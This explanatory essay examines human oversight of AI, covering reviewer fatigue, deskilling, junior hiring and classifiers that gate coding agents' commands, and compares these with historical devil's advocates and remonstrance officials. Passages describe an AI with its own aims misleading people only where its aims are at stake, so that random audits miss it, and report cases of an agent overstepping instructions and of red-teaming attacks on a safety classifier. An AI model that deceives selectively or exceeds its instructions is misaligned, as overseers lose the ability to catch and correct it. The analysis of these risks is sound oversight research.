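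If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so the worker tries less as the AI gets better. In a simple version of the model, the worker's chance of success equals 1 − E, so it falls from 50% to 10% as the AI's chance of success rises from 50% to 90%. Workers try harder when they have the final say, because their effort then counts even if the AI has found something.

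This can make a mediocre AI worse than none. Suppose the worker's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best one. Without AI, the worker always finds it, and the organisation gets 80% of the best possible result. With an AI that has the final say and succeeds half the time, it gets 70%. The organisation gains from the AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

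In an article for Stanford's business school (Miller, 2020), Athey said that a firm might sometimes want to "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention", even if the AI would decide better. The model also allows for "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations workers dislike so much that they do their own research to avoid them. For example, a hiring manager who disagreed with the AI's choices might read every application to make a case for someone else.

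Some experimental evidence supports the idea that better AI reduces people's effort. Collins discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in *Human-AI collaboration*, in which recruiters assessed job applicants with AI help of varying quality. According to Collins, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and made worse assessments than those with the poorer one.

But the argument for worse AI is strongest for middling systems. In the same simple version of the model, an AI that succeeds 99% of the time gives the organisation 99% of the best possible result with almost no human effort. Making a diagnostic system of that quality less accurate to keep doctors alert would harm patients for very little gain.

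The model may also be too optimistic about good AI. In the model's basic form, the AI either finds the best project or finds nothing, and everyone can see which has happened. Reviewers of real systems face errors that look like right answers, so they don't know when their effort is needed.

### What a track record leaves out

All these calculations assume that the AI's error rate is known and applies to the case at hand. A track record can fail to justify deference in several ways, most of which also applied to successful rulers.

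A system's record of being right can't settle questions of value. MAI-DxO's scores are a good reason to believe its diagnosis, but they don't show whether a frail patient should accept a painful treatment for a few more months of life. That depends on what the patient cares about. Similarly, Xerxes' advisers could have been certain that he would conquer Greece and still have wondered whether it was worth the deaths.

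A record may also be a poor guide to cases unlike those in the test. Suppose the AI in the example is right in 99.5% of 9,800 ordinary cases but in only 74.5% of 200 unusual ones. It is still right 99% of the time overall. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and the errors are independent, the reviewer will be right in about three-quarters of their disagreements over the unusual cases, and ought to overrule the AI there. The loan officer relied on the system's general accuracy instead of its accuracy for people with irregular incomes, which was the relevant figure.

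Alexander's record had the same weakness at the Hyphasis. An AI system's record is usually much better evidence than a king's, because researchers can test the system on thousands of cases, while Alexander fought far fewer battles. Researchers can also run new tests on the kinds of cases that worry them.

But testing requires someone to find out the right answer, and sometimes nobody can, as with the loan officer's rejected applicants. UA.News reports that Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO's reasoning at a Boston hospital by comparing its recommendations with doctors' decisions. If the system is better than the doctors, some disagreements will be the doctors' mistakes, and the comparison alone won't show which ones. Patients' later health would be a better guide, but it takes longer to observe and depends on much besides the diagnosis.

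Deference can also make a record misleading, as it did when Crison let Alexander win their race. If reviewers approve nearly everything an AI system produces, and its owners count approvals as successes, the system will seem more accurate than it is. The reviewers will then have even less reason to check it.

The hardest case is a system with aims of its own. The arithmetic is based on accidental errors, but such a system could be accurate when the outcome didn't affect its aims and mislead people on the few occasions when it did. If it misled people in one of 10,000 cases, an auditor who examined 100 of them at random would have a 1% chance of picking that one. Similarly, a royal minister who reported honestly on the harvest for 20 years would have had an excellent record despite lying once about the succession.

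Courtiers knew roughly what their ruler's own aims were, so they could be more suspicious of his judgment about a war that would bring him glory than about where to pitch camp. Someone reviewing an AI system's work often can't tell which of its answers deserve the same suspicion.

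## What happens to the people who are able to check?

The example of 10,000 cases assumed a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, from the first case to the last. Real reviewers can stop paying attention and approve things they would have rejected if they had looked. They can also lose their skill, so that looking no longer helps. And if employers stop training and hiring beginners, nobody will be ready to take over when today's reviewers retire. Attention may come back after a warning or a night's sleep, but replacing a missing generation of experts would take many years.

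Rulers usually removed frank advisers on purpose, as Alexander did with Callisthenes, or passed them over. With AI, an organisation can lose the people who are able to check without anyone intending it. A programmer clicks "approve" because the last 40 commands were fine, a hospital buys software that finds growths in the bowel, and a manager leaves a junior post empty because the work is getting done without it. Each decision may be sensible, and the organisation still has someone with the title of reviewer. The loss may also be harder to reverse, because a new king could recall an exiled adviser, but a company can't rehire engineers who never learned the trade.

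### Attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were capable of saying no. But a plan determines what the user will get, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen in the middle of other work.

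To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether each command may run, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

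Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to explain why the classifier would now replace most permission requests by default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. That could explain why they caught so little overall. It is a poorer explanation for the decline during a session, since the stakes were as low at the start as at the end. (People who had got through 50 requests may have been fast clickers all along, though.)

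In the test, adding a tired person's check to the classifier's seemed to help very little. The classifier alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught six of the 116 it missed, so together they would have blocked 943. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check mattered most.

Some users had already given up on checking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission requests switched off.

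Attentive reviewers can also fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year, and the company met it in the tenth month. By then, the total number of changes had roughly tripled since early 2025, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

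| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. These reviewers gave roughly the same amount of careful attention to much more code, so they don't seem to have become lazier.

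Open-source software shows a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Compared with early 2024, human reviewers in June 2026 were writing 36% as many comments per line on changes with detectable AI use and 46% as many on other changes. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, which would have lowered comments per line even if reviewers had put in the same effort.

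Some code gets no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in a large sample from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place.

### Skill

Deskilling can leave even attentive reviewers unable to spot a mistake. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may lose the ability to notice when a clause is missing. The argument is at least as old as a 1983 paper by Bainbridge on automation, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. It is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests.

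The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared how the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

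AI was not the only thing that had changed when the detection rate fell by an alarming six percentage points in three months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought the extra work might have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Doctors in a hurry would find fewer growths, whether or not they had used AI before.

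The AI-assisted examinations give another reason for doubt. With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it was introduced. If AI had only weakened their unaided performance, we would expect them to do at least as well as before when they had its help. Something else had probably changed too, though this smaller difference could be due to chance.

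*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss of skill among thirteen doctors in Norway. The doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

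| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly between the first and last stages. This result also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage. Beginners normally improve over two years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from the AI.

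Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. In Norway, the AI had been removed before the final measurements. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off after the AI is removed. In that case, the Polish doctors would have lost attention more than skill, which would be better for hospitals that sometimes have to work without the software.

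*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Some evidence even suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that training with AI was associated with better colonoscopies later.

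There is stronger evidence, including a randomised trial, that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half of them could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

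The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding what is wrong with a piece of code. People who check AI-written code need this skill most. The engineers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks, and they probably learned to debug by having to fix them.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who let it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost matching the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

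The quiz came right after the tasks and covered a single library, so it doesn't measure what happens to an engineer over several years. But Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this result, which makes it a little easier to trust than the company's test of permission requests. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, an experiment with logic puzzles published in August 2026, reports a similar result. People asked for AI help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse after the help was removed.

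Nobody knows whether this is happening across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use at work show people applying skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are small. Managers could see a company's output rise for years without noticing that its newest staff were learning very little.

### Supply

How well beginners learn matters less if employers hire fewer of them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed work. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign that AI was displacing workers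 across the whole economy.

AI may not be the cause of the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and note that the pattern weakens when they account for education and that some of the trends began before generative AI. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) adds that conditions in exposed entry-level jobs were already worsening in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic are obvious alternative explanations, and remote work is another. Lambert and Schindler, cited in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), found that the jobs most exposed to AI were largely ones people could do from home, and that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakened when they considered AI exposure and remote work together.

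Researchers also disagree about whether juniors are doing worse than other workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes one study in which firms that adopted AI came to employ fewer juniors relative to seniors, mainly by hiring fewer juniors rather than by dismissing them. It describes another, by Iscenko and Millet, which found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in occupations exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since 2022. According to more recent figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), American advertisements for entry-level jobs were down 7.5% in May 2026 from a year earlier, while those for senior jobs were up 14.7%.

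Companies that use AI most heavily may better indicate what is coming. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, according to People Matters' *Anthropic's junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*, although total technical hires grew. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* reports Kim and Koning's finding that entry-level staff made up 19% of the workforce at start-ups built around AI and 30% at other start-ups. After they adjusted for differences in industry and age, the gap shrank to about four percentage points.

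This does not yet amount to a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Workers in their early twenties rarely catch serious mistakes, and employers seem keen to hire the experienced people who do. But those people learned by doing the routine work that AI has taken over. If companies hire only experienced staff, each can find enough reviewers for now while the profession as a whole trains too few. If reviewers then become scarce, a law requiring competent ones won't help employers find them.

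If society stops training people to check AI systems, how much that matters depends on whether human checkers are still needed in the 2030s. Society will have saved money on training if AI systems can reliably check one another by then, but otherwise it will discover the need too late to train people in time.

### Has the check moved to machines?

Anthropic's test supports the optimistic view. If people miss 86% of dangerous commands and a classifier misses 11%, handing the job to the classifier makes users safer. The human check had mostly stopped working, and keeping it for the sake of human control would have done little to protect them.

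The software company's record also somewhat supports this view. Although people reviewed a smaller share of the code, He and colleagues found that the share of changes programmers later undid fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers were catching what people used to catch. Or people may never have caught very much, since even before human review declined they had approved about half of all the code without comment.

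But programmers only revert a change once someone has noticed a problem with it, so badly organised code or a rare security flaw can remain for years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out slower damage. Reviewing code also teaches the reviewer how the system works. An automated reviewer may catch the same errors, but the people who used to review the code no longer learn from doing so.

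People still have to find out what the automated checkers miss. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had flagged the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked Claude to tidy up some proposed changes, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes were high, and still recommends such review for important changes to live systems.

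One solution is to have people test the classifier that checks commands instead of checking every command themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to get synthetic attacks past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This is a much better use of human attention than clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day. It needs far fewer people, but they have to be very good at it, and they have to be found or trained.

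Checking may also get harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced AI models are becoming more difficult to oversee. Some of the people who build them already depend on AI to understand their own work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

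A classifier's output doesn't show which dangers it missed. Anthropic knew about each of the 52 real cases because an employee had refused to allow the action or because the action had been flagged afterwards. As people stop looking at what their agents do, they will refuse fewer actions, and the company will have fewer real examples of its classifier's mistakes.

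## How did courts, churches and states protect dissent, and did it work?

Even a skilled checker may keep quiet or be ignored. No rule protected Callisthenes or Coenus when they contradicted Alexander, but some churches and states tried to make dissent less risky by making it somebody's job.

### The Promoter of the Faith

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, who argued against making people saints. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, traces the office to a problem in medieval criminal law. Around 1200, Pope Innocent III let church judges open a case because of a suspect's bad reputation, even if nobody had accused him. People suspected that a judge who had drawn up the charge would also find it proved, so church courts began to have a separate official make the accusation.

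The Church considered people for sainthood only if they had a widespread reputation for holiness, so every candidate already had many admirers. Candidates were dead and accused of nothing, so nobody had a natural reason to argue against them.

The sources give different dates for the start of the office of devil's advocate. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, finds the first formal mention under Leo X, who was pope from 1513 to 1521. Gray names Antonio Cerri, whom Urban VIII appointed in January 1631, as the first permanent holder. Catholic Online's *Promotor Fidei* says Clement XI created the office in 1708. Molinari, in *Devil's Advocate*, partly reconciles these accounts by explaining that Clement separated the office from another legal post that year and gave it to a distinguished jurist, Prospero Lambertini. Lambertini held it for 20 years, wrote the standard work on the subject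 and later became pope.

Gray describes how the system worked under the Church's 1917 code of law. Each case began in the candidate's home diocese, where a local promoter drew up questions, called his own witnesses and could demand further inquiries. If Rome took up the case, it ordered a second investigation. This time the Promoter General in Rome chose the local deputies and sent the questions under seal. The deputies therefore answered to him and not to the bishop, who might have wanted a saint from his own diocese.

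The candidate's advocate then summarised the evidence, and one of the Promoter General's assistants checked the summary against the full record. The Promoter General wrote his objections, and the advocate replied in writing. The rules discouraged vague accusations and long quarrels over minor points. Cardinals and other officials weighed the two sides and advised the pope, who made the decision. The exchange took place several times, and the last discussion was in the pope's presence.

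The promoter had more power than most critics. According to Burtsell, no important step in a case was valid without his presence. He suggested natural explanations for miracles and selfish motives for apparently heroic deeds. Catholic Online says a case could not proceed until someone had answered his doubts satisfactorily. The promoter could do this job without disliking the candidate. A canon lawyer whom Gray quotes thought the promoter could admit plain facts in the candidate's favour, but should raise even slight difficulties, because they often turned out to be serious.

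Molinari says that the Church had to abandon several promising cases because nobody could answer the promoter's objections, and that his criticism forced supporters to research the successful ones more thoroughly. The entry gives no figures. The abandoned cases show that the promoter's objections could change the result, but they don't prove he was right, because there is no independent way to find out whether someone deserved to be a saint.

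In 1979 Fabijan Veraja, an official in the Vatican's historical section, complained that the exchange often looked like "a purely academic exercise" which taught nobody anything about the candidate. He wanted scholars to examine the documents instead. Michele D'Alfonso, who worked as an advocate in these cases, replied that only a confrontation between opposing sides could give the Church enough certainty. Gray finds that D'Alfonso relied heavily on loyalty to the traditional system, while Veraja could point to what the historical section had achieved since 1930.

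The historians largely won with the rules John Paul II introduced in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (1983). A Vatican official called a relator now prepares each case with an outside collaborator, and the promoter chairs the theologians' meeting and votes in it. Gray points out that the law no longer requires the promoter to oppose the candidate, and that nobody else at the theologians' or cardinals' meetings has that duty. The relator is supposed to report problems but must also produce a balanced account. If all the experts approve, the cardinals may never hear an argument against the candidate.

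Alberto Royo Mejía, who held the post in 2024, takes a different view. He says in Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024) that the idea behind the job hasn't changed. Both he and Gray could be right, because a conscientious promoter can keep looking for objections even though no rule requires him to.

### Did more saints follow because the devil's advocate had gone?

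People sometimes cite the rise in new saints as proof that the old promoter had kept the number down. *Martyrs and Confessors* (McCleary and Barro, 2022) counts beatifications, the step before canonisation. Up to 1977, the Church beatified an average of 0.7 "confessors" (people honoured for a virtuous life rather than martyrdom) and five martyrs a year. Under John Paul II, who became pope in 1978, the averages rose to 12 confessors and 40 martyrs.

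But the 1983 reforms changed more than the promoter's role. According to McCleary and Barro, they cut the waiting period before a case could begin from 50 years to five, and the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one. They also gave local bishops the task of starting cases and gathering evidence. McCleary and Barro think John Paul II was also responding to competition from Pentecostal churches, and he might have named many more saints even under the old rules.

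Part of the increase may also have come from clearing a backlog. Royo told Catholic World Report that the old process was like a tight funnel, because one promoter had to study every case. This bottleneck was a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the promoter had been keeping out bad candidates.

Even if the promoter's new role caused the entire rise, that would not show that the Church had begun to make mistakes. The old promoter might have blocked unworthy candidates or delayed worthy ones. To find out, someone would have to know which newer cases would have failed under the old procedure, and why.

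### Wei Zheng and the emperor who listened

Imperial China had censors, who investigated officials, and remonstrance officials, who criticised the emperor's decisions. The two jobs overlapped, and under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) censors did much of both. Under the Tang dynasty, founded in 618, officials in the Chancellery also reviewed the emperor's orders and could send them back.

Wei Zheng, the most famous remonstrance official, had served the elder brother of the future Emperor Taizong and urged the brother to act against Taizong before it was too late. In 626 Taizong killed the brother and took the throne. He nevertheless gave Wei a post whose duties included telling the emperor when he was wrong.

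The *Zizhi Tongjian*, an eleventh-century history, describes one of their disputes. Taizong had approved a plan to conscript strong young men below the usual age. Wei refused several times to sign the order, and Taizong angrily sent for him. Wei said the emperor had promised to govern in good faith but had already broken his word to the people more than once. Taizong dropped the plan and gave Wei a gold jar.

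Early in his reign, Taizong also had remonstrance officials attend when his chief ministers discussed policy with him. They heard the reasons for a proposal while he could still change it, and didn't have to object after he had announced it in public.

Wei's safety depended on the emperor's temper. In a well-known story, Taizong came back from an audience threatening to kill Wei, whom he called a country bumpkin. Empress Zhangsun put on her ceremonial robes and congratulated him, explaining that only a wise ruler could have so honest a minister. A minister would be unwise to rely on such an intervention.

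After Wei died in 643, Taizong came to suspect Wei of having belonged to a faction and had his memorial stone pulled down. In 645 Taizong led a failed campaign against Goguryeo, a kingdom in Korea and Manchuria. He then had the stone put back up, saying that Wei would have stopped him. But other officials had objected to the campaign, and Taizong had overruled them. Wei's office survived him, but much of its influence had come from his relationship with Taizong.

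These stories may be unreliable, because Taizong cared how historians would portray him and later writers used him as a model for their own emperors. Wei's refusal to sign is more useful evidence than the gold jar, because it shows a procedure that could delay an order until the two men had argued about it.

### Hai Rui and the emperor who did not reply

In 1566 Hai Rui, an official in the revenue ministry, sent a memorial (a formal letter) to the Jiajing emperor of the Ming dynasty. The emperor had not held regular audiences for more than 20 years and spent much of his time on Taoist rituals that he hoped would make him immortal. Hai told him that people had long thought he was in the wrong, that senior ministers flattered him to keep their salaries, and that junior ones pretended to agree because they feared punishment.

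According to the official *History of Ming*, Hai had bought himself a coffin and said goodbye to his family. The emperor threw the memorial on the floor and ordered his men to seize Hai before he could run away. A eunuch told the emperor about the coffin and said that Hai did not intend to run. The emperor picked up the memorial, read it several times and sighed. He then kept it for months without answering.

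Eventually the emperor had Hai imprisoned. The judges recommended death, but the emperor neither confirmed the sentence nor released him. When a minor official guessed that the emperor didn't want to kill Hai and asked for his release, the emperor had that official flogged and imprisoned. Hai got out only because the emperor died in early 1567.

Hai became a hero, but he did not change the way the emperor governed. He was not a censor or a remonstrance official at the time, but other officials could also send memorials. The posts for objecting still existed, but using them took extraordinary courage. In 1524 the same emperor had ordered beatings for well over a hundred officials who protested at the palace, and more than a dozen of them died.

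Hai also had a harder task than Wei, who objected to an order that still needed his own signature. Hai was criticizing the way an emperor had lived for decades, and the emperor could go on living that way without answering him.

### The court fool

Some rulers kept a licensed fool, who could say things that would have ruined a minister. The Chinese historian Sima Qian, who died early in the first century BC, tells of Zhan, a jester at the Qin court. The Second Emperor, who took the throne in 210 BC, wanted to lacquer the walls of his capital. Zhan called it a splendid idea, because the walls would be too slippery for an enemy to climb. The only difficulty, he said, would be building a drying room big enough to hold them. The emperor laughed and gave up the plan.

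A joke of this kind lets a ruler change his mind without losing an argument. It is also fairly safe for the fool, because nobody has to take him seriously. But that means the ruler can laugh and then do what he was going to do anyway.

The licence also had limits. In 1637 Charles I imposed a new prayer book on Scotland with the support of William Laud, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and riots broke out. Charles's fool, Archibald Armstrong, is said to have called out to Laud, "Who's the fool now?" In March 1638 the king's council ordered that Armstrong should have his coat pulled over his head and lose his job. His criticism had some merit, since Charles was at war with the Scots the following year.

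It is hard to say how often fools improved a decision. Beatrice Otto's *Fools Are Everywhere* (2001) collects stories about them from many countries, but people had more reason to write down jokes that worked than jokes that an emperor ignored. Fools also had no right to see state papers and no duty to study them, so they could point out that lacquering a city wall was silly but would have been less help in checking the accounts.

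### Israel's devil's advocates

In the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. It therefore took Egyptian troop movements near the Suez Canal for an exercise. A young intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote in early October that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the warning up. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

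After the war, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. It was nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the department employed experienced officers whom other analysts respected. They could send their papers directly to the director of military intelligence and other decision-makers, so an unsympathetic superior could not bury a warning as Siman-Tov's superior had done. They also wrote about possible disasters that most of the defence establishment considered unlikely.

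On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The following month the *New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised the analyst's work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

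That analyst did not work for the devil's advocate department. Israeli media have reported that the department also gave warnings in the weeks before the attack and questioned the belief that Hamas was deterred. It is unclear from public accounts how specific those warnings were and how seriously senior officers took them. The accounts don't establish that the department predicted the attack or that it failed to notice any danger.

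Either way, Israel had a permanent devil's advocate and at least one sincere dissenter, and was still taken by surprise. Perhaps a department that always argues the opposite is easy to discount, since its colleagues know it would have written a contrary paper whatever the evidence. But it would be unfair to judge the department by this failure alone, because if it had prevented an earlier mistake, nobody outside the army might have heard about it.

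### What experiments show

Psychologists have tested whether people can take a dissenter seriously when they know the dissent is part of a job. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared authentic dissenters, who believed the opposing view they argued, with devil's advocates, who were assigned to argue it. Some groups knew that their devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that their devil's advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know what their devil's advocate thought. Groups with an authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

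An earlier study suggested that this was because a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, and did less to make them consider alternatives.

In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, whereas a sincere opponent is like a smack on the head. This explains why an insincere devil's advocate would be ineffective, but it is a weaker explanation for why the devil's advocate who believed what they were saying still did worse than an ordinary dissenter. Perhaps the role itself gives listeners an excuse not to take the argument personally. If so, giving an organisation's most sincere critic an official title could make that person easier to ignore.

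Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, everyone had privately chosen the same option beforehand, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' tendency to look mostly for information that supported their favourite option. Confidence seemed to explain part of the effect, as people who are less sure of themselves have more reason to look at the other side.

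Combining genuine disagreement with a devil's advocate may work better still. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. The tendency was weaker in groups whose members had started with different preferences and also used a devil's advocate, possibly because the procedure let people who already had doubts keep expressing them.

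Other evidence is more favourable. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making*, found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation without criticism. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the research as mixed, with some evidence that devil's advocacy improves a group's performance.

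These results are compatible because a devil's advocate can be better than no criticism, which is the comparison Schwenk made, and worse than a sincere critic, which is the comparison Nemeth and colleagues made.

A devil's advocate is most useful when sincere critics are silent or don't exist. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, recommends, roughly, that organisations forget about devil's advocates and encourage real dissent. It notes that appointed advocates often don't try very hard because they have little to gain from winning. But the experiments with authentic dissenters began with someone who disagreed and was willing to say so. Taizong's successors and Xerxes may have had plenty of authentic dissenters at court who were too frightened to speak.

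The experiments also tested a much weaker institution than the Promoter of the Faith. He had months of evidence and could delay the decision, while a participant in an experiment usually plays a role for part of an afternoon. Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that worked more like the Promoter. After choosing a stock, the firm had someone spend several days writing a paper on why the choice was wrong and then defend the paper under questioning. Nemeth thought this was about as close as an organisation could get to authentic dissent without a real dissenter.

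*Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019) reports that dissent can improve a group's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong and the others don't value them. This suggests that checkers may be useful even when they are less reliable than the people or systems they check.

### Five conditions

In the more successful arrangements, the critic had a duty to object, knew the subject, saw the evidence and was safe from reprisal, and the decision-maker had to answer the objection before acting.

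| | Duty to object | Access to evidence | Protection | Competence | Answer required before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter before 1983 | Yes | Full | Strong | High | Yes |
| Promoter since 1983 | No | Good | Strong | High | Not always |
| Wei Zheng | Yes | Good | Only the emperor's goodwill | High | Sometimes |
| Hai Rui | Not as part of his job | Mostly public facts | None | High | No |
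| Court fool | No | Poor | Limited | Varied | No |
| Israeli department | Yes | Good | Apparently strong | High | No |

These cases are few, and a different selection could easily make another feature look important. Taizong listened to Wei for years without the kind of legal protection the promoter had, so a patient ruler can make up for a missing rule, though a critic can't know how long that patience will last.

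A duty to object protects critics in a way that permission does not. When officials are free to stay silent, a ruler can treat an objection as a sign of disloyalty. When they are required to object, he learns much less about their loyalty from an objection, but he also learns less about the proposal, because they would have objected anyway. This may be why people discount devil's advocates.

The Church's old procedure dealt with that problem by requiring the advocate to answer the promoter's objection, whether or not the promoter believed it. The cardinals then judged the reply before the pope decided. The reply needed a separate judge because a decision-maker who may approve his own answer can satisfy the rule without addressing the objection.

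Critics need access to information and competence to raise objections worth answering. The promoter's assistants checked the advocate's summary against the original record, so the people seeking a canonization could not control what their critic saw. The fool was good at spotting absurdity, but most bad plans are less obviously absurd than lacquering a city wall.

Requiring answers to objections also delays decisions, which matters more when they are urgent. The Church could wait because the candidates for sainthood were already dead. A general who had to answer every objection in writing before moving his troops might lose the battle in the meantime. When delay is dangerous, only a few objections can be allowed to stop a decision.

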